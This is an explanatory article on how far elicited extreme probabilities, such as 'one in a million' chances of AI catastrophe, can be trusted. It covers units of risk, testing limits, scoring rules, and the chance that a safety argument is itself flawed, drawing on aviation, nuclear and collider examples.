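# Elicited judgments of extreme probabilities in AI risk arguments

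## What a one-in-a-million judgment claims

An elicited judgment is a probability that comes from asking a person or a language model, not from counting outcomes. People who assess the risks of advanced AI rely on such judgments because the events that worry them most have never happened. Some of these probabilities are extreme, meaning about one in ten thousand or lower, or about 99.99% or higher, as in "99.9999% safe". Researchers in statistics, psychology and engineering have long disagreed about how much a decision-maker can learn from such extreme figures.

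A typical example is "the chance that this model causes a catastrophe is one in a million". Nobody can check or act on this claim as it stands, because it has no unit.

### Units and events

A failure rate is the probability of failure per stated unit, such as per query, per hour, per year or per deployment. If the speaker meant one in a million (10⁻⁶) per query, and the model answers a billion queries a day, the expected number of failures is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or 1,000 a day. If the speaker meant 10⁻⁶ per year, the expected number is one failure in a million years. At a billion queries a day, or about 365 billion a year, the second claim requires a per-query rate of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A rate per deployment is less clear than either, because a deployment can last an afternoon or three years.

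Converting a per-query probability into the chance of at least one failure also requires assuming that failures are independent. If each of *n* queries fails with probability *p*, that chance is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *np* when *np* is small. For a million queries at *p* = 10⁻⁶, it is about 63%. Real failures may cluster, since a prompt that defeats a safeguard once will probably defeat it again. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it lowers the chance of seeing any in a given period and increases the number in periods that have them.

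Older industries have had to settle the same question. Aviation bodies report accidents per million flights, per million departures or per million flight hours, and the International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because time of exposure "relates best to our lives".

A one-in-a-million judgment needs a defined event as well as a unit for the rate. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a guideline that a "large release" of radioactive material should have a frequency below one in a million per year of reactor operation, but it was unclear what counted as "large". According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the staff spent years trying to settle on a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition, combined with the 10⁻⁶ figure, would be several orders of magnitude (factors of ten)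 stricter than the agency's own health objectives, and the Commission let them stop working on one. "Catastrophe", in a claim about an AI model, is at least as vague as "large release".

### Frequency and degree of belief

Even when the unit and the event are defined, "chance" can mean either a long-run frequency or a degree of belief. A long-run frequency is the share of trials in which the event happens over a very large number of trials. A failure rate per query is naturally a frequency, because we can estimate it by running the model on many queries and counting the failures. A degree of belief is how confident a particular person is that the event will happen. We can't repeat this model's release many times and count the catastrophes, so anyone who puts a number on the catastrophe is reporting a degree of belief.

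A one-in-a-million probability can be interpreted as a betting price. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is *p* should consider *p* dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. At one in a million, a ticket that pays $1 million is worth $1. An expert who gives that probability should therefore be willing to sell such tickets for a little over $1 each, risking a loss of about $1 million on every one. If the expert wants $100, that price corresponds to a probability of one in ten thousand. Part of the gap may be ordinary dislike of large losses. Bets on a catastrophe are also flawed because the winner may not survive to collect.

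A comparison with a lottery avoids the first problem. The expert chooses between two bets with the same prize, one that the event will happen and one that a blind draw from an urn of a million balls will pick the only red ball. If the expert has no preference, their degree of belief is one in a million. Where a prize makes no sense, as with human extinction, the expert can still say which of the two is more likely. Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, lists everyday events that can replace the urn. The chance of a royal flush in the next five cards is about 1 in 650,000, and lightning strikes about 1 in 280,000 Americans in a year. So an expert who gives a catastrophe one chance in a million this year is claiming that it is less likely than a royal flush in the next five cards. Some experts will stand by that claim, and others will want to revise their estimate. The comparison clarifies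 what they mean but doesn't test whether they are right.

The two meanings often combine, because people hold beliefs about frequencies. An expert might be 95% confident that a model's failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per query, which makes the figure an upper bound. Teaching material from the Open University on communicating risk also treats "one in a million" as an upper bound, with the actual risk probably much lower and possibly zero. That reading suits estimates that analysts designed to err on the high side, but an expert answering without preparation may not have allowed for such a margin.

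A one-in-a-million judgment may also be an average of very different rates. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the yearly rate is 10⁻⁸ and gives a 1% chance to its being 10⁻⁴. The mean is then almost exactly 10⁻⁶, although the expert is sure that the rate is not 10⁻⁶. The expert's best guess is a hundred times lower, and nearly all of the expected harm comes from the unlikely case in which the rate is a hundred times higher. A colleague who is sure that the rate is 10⁻⁶ would report the same number.

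### Odds and powers of ten

One in ten thousand and one in a million differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the first implies 100 times as many failures. This difference is hard to see on a scale from 0 to 1, so people who work with extreme probabilities tend to use odds and logarithms. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For one in a million the odds are 1 to 999,999, which is practically equal to the probability. For 99.9999% they are 999,999 to 1. The base-10 logarithms of these odds are about −6 and +6, and each step of one is a factor of ten in the odds.

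The scale shows how much evidence it takes to justify a small probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event is coming divided by its probability if it is not. An assessor who starts at one in a hundred that a model is dangerous and ends at one in a million has moved four steps, so the evidence must be about 10,000 times as probable for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If every safe model passes a test and a dangerous model passes it one time in ten, a pass moves the assessor one step. Four such tests would be enough, provided that passing some of them doesn't make a dangerous model more likely to pass the rest.

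Independence matters whenever people combine small probabilities. Ritchie's scale uses the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability, so the values for independent events add. Tomorrow being one's birthday scores 2.6 and being struck by lightning within the year scores 5.4, so both together score 8.0. If two events share a cause, the sum overstates how unlikely it is that both happen, sometimes by several points.

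### Three levels of information

Whether an extreme judgment is informative depends on how it is used. The least demanding use is ranking. Suppose three kinds of failure have true yearly rates of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, and an expert estimates them at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. Every estimate is a thousand times too low, but the order is right, so a manager who can fund only one fix will still choose the most frequent failure.

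The same expert would mislead a regulator whose limit is 10⁻⁵ per year, because all three would pass on the expert's figures when two of them actually exceed the limit. To compare an estimate with a limit, the regulator needs the estimate to have the right order of magnitude, or at least an error smaller than its distance from the limit.

A one-in-a-million judgment must be most accurate when it is added to or multiplied by other numbers, as in an expected number of deaths, a cost-benefit comparison, or the probability of a chain of component failures. Modest errors then build up. If five probabilities are each too low by a factor of three, their product is too low by a factor of 243.

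Psychologists and forecasters assess a set of judgments by its calibration and its discrimination. Judgments are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability occurs. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to more likely events. A person can have either one without the other. A forecaster who gives every reactor the industry's average accident rate is well calibrated but cannot tell a good plant from a bad one. The expert with the three failure rates discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Ranking requires only discrimination, but the other two uses also require calibration at the extreme end of the scale, where checking it takes an enormous number of cases.

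### Why AI arguments reach for such numbers

Other industries have published figures for how much risk is tolerable, but AI has few of its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI-specific risk standards date from before general-purpose systems, so writers on AI look to aviation, nuclear power and industrial safety. The main official sources for those fields are the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on certifying airliners; the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals; and the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

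| Body | Event | Figure | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | One particular failure condition that would kill several people, usually with loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour | Part of the evidence for certification |
| NRC | Damage to the reactor core | Below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | Benchmark for judging regulations |
| NRC | Large release of radioactive material | Below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | General guideline |
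| HSE | Death of an individual | 10⁻⁶ per year | Below this, "broadly acceptable" |
| HSE | Death of an individual member of the public | 10⁻⁴ per year | Above this, unacceptable |
| HSE | One industrial accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year | Above this, intolerable |

The units and what is at risk differ from row to row. HSE's one in a million applies to each exposed person separately. For an accident that kills 50 people at once, its limit is 200 times higher. A writer who borrows "one in a million" from HSE as a limit on AI catastrophe is therefore applying a figure for individual deaths to something else. Officials can check individual risks by counting deaths across a whole country. HSE put the public's yearly risk of death from the use of gas at 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over five years and the population of Great Britain. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone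 on Earth would produce the same expected number of deaths as a one-in-a-million yearly risk to each person, around 8,000 a year, but there would be no deaths to count until the year it happened.

These limits also came from rough reasoning. The FAA traces its 10⁻⁹ to British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. For the general British rules, they then assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred to get 10⁻⁹. HSE's limit for accidents with 50 deaths is based on the risk from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which government ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. Such limits are policy choices, so rough reasoning does them no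 great harm, but an estimate compared with a limit is a claim about the world and has to be accurate enough for the comparison. The FAA generally reads "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ as allowing a factor of three.

None of the three bodies decides on the number alone. For its most severe category, the FAA considers a purely quantitative demonstration generally insufficient, and it does not accept 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The NRC's figures rest on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which splits an accident into component events, gives each a probability, and combines the probabilities. In 1990 the Commission judged PRA results still too uncertain for such objectives to serve as licensing requirements. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks.

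AI risk thresholds have so far been mostly qualitative, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call for measurable ones. They describe a proposal to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set level of harm, with a deployment pause or a mandatory audit as the consequence. By their summary, California's Senate Bill 53 has developers assess risks of events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but doesn't specify a probability.

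European rules come closer to requiring an estimate, though it need not be a number. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative form. They can give a score such as "moderate", a grid entry such as "unlikely" by "high impact", or a percentage range set against a range of damage in euros. Their methods must be "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this phrase. Developers also set their own criteria for which risks are acceptable. The pressure for a figure like 10⁻⁶ therefore comes less from the rules than from the comparison with aircraft and reactors, and from developers' wish to argue that a system is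 safe enough. They usually do this through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

According to Jackson and colleagues, a developer who wants a number can get it from experiments, historical incidents or expert judgment. Experiments and incidents provide little evidence about catastrophes, so developers have to rely more on experts. But experts rely on the same tests and incidents, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed answers without prior data to calibrate on. This bears on the European code, which requires signatories to add a safety margin to their acceptance decisions and to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other uncertainties, when setting it.

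## How much data it takes to check such a small probability

To check a claim that something fails once in a million times, an assessor can run the system and count the failures, or collect the judge's earlier claims of the same kind and count how many of the events happened. The European code's mention of the accuracy of past assessments refers to the second method. Both methods use the same arithmetic, which starts with what an assessor can conclude after seeing no failures.

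### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, so we solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in keyhole operations. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. A bound of 10⁻⁶ takes three million trials if none fails, and about 4.7 million if one does.

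Good systems can easily fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ has only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 60 times lower than the bound the test supports.

A short test provides little evidence about a very small probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 X-ray patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk is at most 1.8%. That limit is twelve times the old agent's known risk, so the results don't show that the new agent is as safe as the old one.

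### What the prior contributes

To get the probability that the next trial will fail, which the rule of three doesn't give, an assessor needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of *p* before the test. If the prior is uniform, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the density after *n* clean trials proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The mean of that distribution, 1/(*n* + 2), is the probability of failure on the next trial, so it takes about a million clean trials to get down to one in a million. The 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/(*n* + 1), almost the same as the rule of three's 3/*n*.

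The formula gives 1/2 with no trials and 1 in 12 after ten clean trials. Few people would start at 1/2 for a system that engineers had designed to be safe. Suppose one assessor uses the formula and a second starts with a mean of one in a million, held as firmly as if a million trials had already supported it. After 1,000 clean trials, the first assessor's probability of failure on the next trial is about 1 in 1,000, and the second's is 1 in 1,001,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 1,000 despite the same data, and the second assessor has learned almost nothing from the test. Their estimates come within a factor of two only after a million clean trials.

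Choosing a neutral prior doesn't help, because statisticians use several and these give different results when there are no failures. Winkler and colleagues found that after ten trials without a failure, the 95% bound ranged from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior. They prefer an informed prior. Using one based on the old contrast agent's record lowered the bound for the same 167 patients from 1.8% to 0.11%.

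This seems right for a drug with a known predecessor. But for a new kind of AI system, the prior is an elicited judgment, so if an assessor arrives at 10⁻⁶ after a short test, that number comes mostly from their prior. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem by using only a few prior beliefs that the assessor can defend and assuming the worst about the rest of the prior.

An upper bound can also mislead when analysts use it in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The programme had previously produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended heavily on the test's false positive rate. The rule of three gave a high, supposedly cautious figure for that rate, which put her chance of illness at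 about 2%. With the authors' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it was about 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds.

### Why testing can't establish ultra-high reliability

In 1993 two pairs of researchers used this kind of arithmetic to argue that nobody could show that complex software met aviation's reliability targets.

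In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. To tell this system from one ten times worse, with small chances of error either way, they would need to see three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

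Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 at the first stage of debugging to 0.0008 at the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and at ten inputs per second it would take about 340,000 years to find the last one. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

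A third approach is to build a very reliable system from moderately reliable parts. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system fails about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Without independence, the hourly rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

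Checking whether the versions fail independently would itself take too much testing. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so independence predicts joint failures at around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷, engineers could test for 100 years and probably not see a joint failure. The assumption has done badly where experimenters could check it. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written, ran them on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence predicted.

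Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They consider an observer who has no useful prior knowledge and sees a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀), so the chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is one half. To give the program an even chance of running another 10⁹ hours without failure, the observer must already have seen it do so for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years.

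They also calculated how confident a better-informed observer would have to be before testing. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the program has run without failure for 1,000. In their example, an observer who puts the chance at 50% after the test must have put it at about 46% beforehand, so the test added about four percentage points.

Other evidence helps only to a limited extent. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems out of ten, an observer who began with a uniform prior should give the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of falling short of that reliability. Combining a good record with a failure-free test helps, but Littlewood and Strigini don't think it comes close to closing a gap of several orders of magnitude.

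They still considered the targets sensible. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Some complex products, such as telephone switches, have reached very high reliability, but their makers could show it only after many copies had been in use for a long time. The aviation industry's software guidelines of the time set no numerical error rate, because no available method could support one with enough confidence. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

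Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their expected test time falls to 16 days.

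Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many test queries at once. A developer can check a rate of 10⁻⁶ per query if somebody can grade three million answers and the test queries resemble real use. But for a model that answers a billion queries a day, a rate of one failure in a million years is too low to check, because it would take about 10¹⁸ queries without a failure, or three million years of the model's normal traffic.

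### Checking the judge

Suppose an expert repeatedly judges that an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Each judgment about a separate event is one trial, which counts as a failure if the event happens. If the expert makes 3,000 such judgments and none of the events happens, then by the rule of three their average true probability is at most about 10⁻³, a thousand times the stated figure. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁶ would take three million judgments without an event. At ten judgments a week, it would take about six years to make 3,000 and nearly 6,000 years to make three million.

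It is much easier to show that the expert is wrong. If the true average is 10⁻³, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 3,000 events will happen, compared with 0.3% if the expert is accurate. One event would be strong evidence of overconfidence, provided that someone was counting the judgments from the start and didn't pick out a famous error afterwards.

| True average probability of events judged "one in a million" | Judgments needed for a 95% chance of at least one event | Chance that an accurate judge would see an event in that many |
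|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 0.03% |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 26% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 95% |

It takes little data to expose gross overconfidence but a lot to confirm accuracy, and detecting a tenfold error is nearly as hard. If an expert assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ to each of 300,000 events, at least one will probably occur if the true rate is 10⁻⁵, but there is a one-in-four chance of that even if the expert is right.

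Pooling many experts' judgments provides enough data sooner, but the result describes the panel rather than any one member. The judgments must also concern independent events. Three thousand judgments about the same AI model, all resting on the belief that its safeguards work, provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than 3,000.

An average can also hide a single very bad judgment. If 2,999 of the events have negligible probabilities and the last has a 50% chance, the average is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, and half the time none of the events will happen. This may be the more realistic worry for AI, where an expert could be right about nearly every remote risk and badly wrong about the one that matters most.

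### Why scoring rules give weak feedback

Forecasters usually learn how well they are doing from a scoring rule, which turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. A rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating what they believe. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, in units called nats.

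Suppose the true probability is 10⁻³ and the forecaster says 10⁻⁶. Under the Brier score, the expected loss compared with a correct forecast is the squared difference between the two numbers, (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁶)², or about 10⁻⁶. Under the log score it is

10⁻³ × ln(10⁻³/10⁻⁶) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.006 nats.

A forecaster who says 55% when the truth is 50% incurs an expected Brier penalty of 0.0025, 2,500 times the penalty for being wrong by a factor of 1,000 at the extreme. In a tournament that averages Brier scores over ordinary questions, the extreme error would be too small to notice. Under the log score, the two mistakes are about equally bad, with penalties of 0.005 and 0.006 nats.

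These are averages. In most periods the event doesn't happen, and the overconfident forecaster's 10⁻⁶ then scores slightly better than 10⁻³ under either rule. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 such forecasts will pass without an event, in which case the overconfident forecaster will have the better total.

In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), Serafini, Naylor and colleagues examined scores at a true probability of 0.001, similar to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck. They give formulas for the mean and variance of the difference between two forecasters' scores. If one forecaster gives the correct probability of 10⁻³ and the other gives 10⁻⁶, the expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 16,000 forecasts under the Brier score and 5,500 under the log score. They recommend calculating a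 confidence interval for the difference and declaring no winner when the data can't distinguish the forecasters.

The Brier score can also favor false certainty. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, points out that when the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400, even though zero calls a real risk impossible and 1 in 400 is only 2.5 times too high. Jewson argues that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with a likelihood-based one, which is in effect the log score. The log score penalizes false certainty properly, because a forecaster who says zero suffers an infinite loss if the event happens. But a single unexpected event can then decide the ranking of forecasters, so the log score still needs a long record.

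### Tail calibration

Many risk forecasts give a probability distribution for a quantity such as rainfall, financial loss or deaths, rather than a single probability for a yes-or-no event. The part that matters most is the tail, where the extreme values are. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

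Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve this problem. They propose checking the tail directly by choosing a high threshold and testing two things. The first is whether outcomes exceed the threshold as often as forecast. The assessor divides the number of outcomes above the threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it, and the ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises. The second is whether the outcomes above the threshold are as severe as forecast. For each one, the assessor finds its position, on a scale from 0 to 1, within the part of its forecast distribution that lies beyond the threshold. If the forecasts are right, these positions are spread evenly.

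Both checks are necessary. A forecaster whose tail probabilities are all a thousand times too low can pass the severity check perfectly, because the sizes of the extreme events that do happen still match the forecast.

Allen and colleagues applied the method to one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018. They compared two ways of correcting the raw forecasts, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. The logistic version did about 1% better on a standard score, but its tails were much too light, so it badly underestimated heavy rain. The other version was well calibrated for heavy rain, which made it the better choice for predicting floods despite its slightly worse score.

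The study used 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. Its highest threshold was around the 99.5th percentile, or a 1-in-200 event, so roughly 400 observations were above it. Collecting 400 observations of one-in-a-million rainfall at the same stations would take nearly 10,000 years of daily records. Checking tail calibration therefore reveals errors that ordinary scores miss, but only within the range of the data. Beyond that range, an assessor has to extrapolate by assuming that the tail keeps its shape.

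### Well founded without being testable

A defender of extreme judgments can reply that a probability doesn't need a track record if there are good reasons for it. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, acknowledge that calibration is hard to measure for rare events, but they give the example of the UK national lottery, where a given set of numbers had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning. That probability comes from counting the possible sets, so people could believe it without watching 42 million draws.

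This reply is correct, and it also applies to some engineering. If electrically isolated hardware components with separate power supplies wear out independently, engineers can measure each component's failure rate, which is high enough to test, and multiply the results. Butler and Finelli call the independence assumption reasonable for physical failures of hardware, although nobody can prove it or test it at the extreme. They reject it for software because design errors come from human reasoning, not the laws of physics.

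In both cases the small probability comes from combining larger ones that people can check. A lottery operator can use a few thousand draws to check whether the balls are equally likely to come up, since each ball should appear in about one draw in eight. An expert who gives one in a million for an AI catastrophe could in principle do the same, by naming the steps that would all have to go wrong and the evidence about each. Without such an argument, the main support for the number is the expert's record on similar questions, and no expert has the three million resolved judgments needed to check it.

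Even a calculated probability can be wrong. Goodwin and Wright cite the stock market crash of 1987, a fall of 20 standard deviations. Financial models often assume a normal distribution, under which such a fall should not happen in billions of lifetimes of the universe. The models were based on plenty of data, but the data contained few extreme days and the assumed distribution was wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest giving the assumption its own probability and, to be conservative, treating the system as certain to fail if the assumption is false. If engineers calculate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ but allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that the components are not independent, they can claim a failure probability no lower than about 10⁻³. The same reasoning applies to any argument for an extreme probability that might contain an error.

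## The chance that the safety argument is itself wrong

Littlewood and Strigini considered a single assumption in a reliability calculation. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies similar reasoning to any scientific estimate of a very small risk, without assuming that disaster is certain if the estimate is wrong.

An expert who calculates a probability gets it from an argument, so the number holds only if the argument is sound. The expert can allow for a mistake in one part of the argument, but allowing for a mistake in the whole would take a further argument, which could also be wrong. A decision-maker needs a probability that covers both cases. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the rules of probability give

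P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The expert's figure is P(X|A). The formula's second term, the flaw term, is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed.

Suppose an expert's argument puts the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻⁶, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe. The flaw term is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, ten times the expert's figure, and the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The table keeps the same flaw term and changes only the expert's figure.

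| Expert's figure | Overall probability | Share due to the flaw term |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.99% |

Possible flaws in the argument barely affect the 1% estimate. But if an expert spends years lowering an estimate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, the overall probability falls by only about a tenth. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would leave the overall probability at 10⁻⁵, unless the proof were less likely to be flawed than the earlier argument.

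When an expert's calculated risk is already close to zero, allowing for flaws in the argument nearly always raises the estimate. A flaw could in principle mean that the risk is even lower, but almost all other possible values are higher. For the same reason, allowing for flaws lowers an estimated probability of safety like 99.9999%.

An interviewer can also use the formula to check whether elicited judgments are consistent. An expert's overall probability of 10⁻⁶ should already include the chance that their reasoning is wrong. If the expert puts that chance at one in a thousand, they must also believe that catastrophe would have a probability of less than about one in a thousand if their reasoning were wrong. The interviewer can ask whether the expert believes this.

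### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts often deal with parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the value of an input, such as the mass of an asteroid. They can handle it inside the calculation by giving the input a range of values and averaging the results. But trying a range of masses won't correct a calculation that leaves out a planet whose gravity matters, a problem analysts call model uncertainty. Ord and colleagues consider this two-way division too crude because it leaves out arithmetical mistakes and errors in the background theory.

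They divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newtonian mechanics. The model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation turns this into a probability of impact. The chance that the argument is sound is then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newtonian mechanics can be adequate for asteroids though not for electrons. If each factor is 99.9%, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

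All three kinds of error have happened in serious work. An error of theory led Lord Kelvin to calculate from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundred times too young. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay generates heat. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

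Designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium in the bomb, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues use published error rates. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000. Under a statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, although physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers.

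To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues use data from hospitals, where staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. Risk analysts are probably more careful, but they doubt that analysts are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Audits of spreadsheets have found error rates of around 88%.

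These rates measure different things. An assessor who counts every error as a flaw will get a high P(not A), but should then assign a low P(X|not A), because most of these errors would not overturn a safety argument. An assessor who counts only errors that destroy the conclusion will get a lower P(not A) and a higher P(X|not A). Either definition works, but combining the first assessor's P(not A) with the second's P(X|not A) overstates the risk. One in a thousand is therefore a plausible round number for a careful argument, but nobody has measured the rate for safety arguments specifically.

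### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues test their argument on two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Some people feared that RHIC would create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. In 1999 a group of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would end up inside stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The physicists calculated from this that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

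The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated limit on the risk.

The physicists also misinterpreted their own result. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) quotes their conclusion that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their upper limit on the risk was 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Over 500 million years, that limit allowed an expected total of one catastrophe, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Over the planned ten years of operation, it allowed up to 120 expected deaths among six billion people. Kent stresses that the limit was an upper bound, not an estimate. Checking the theory, model or arithmetic would not have caught the mistake, because it was in how the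 physicists interpreted the number.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw that experts had missed in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

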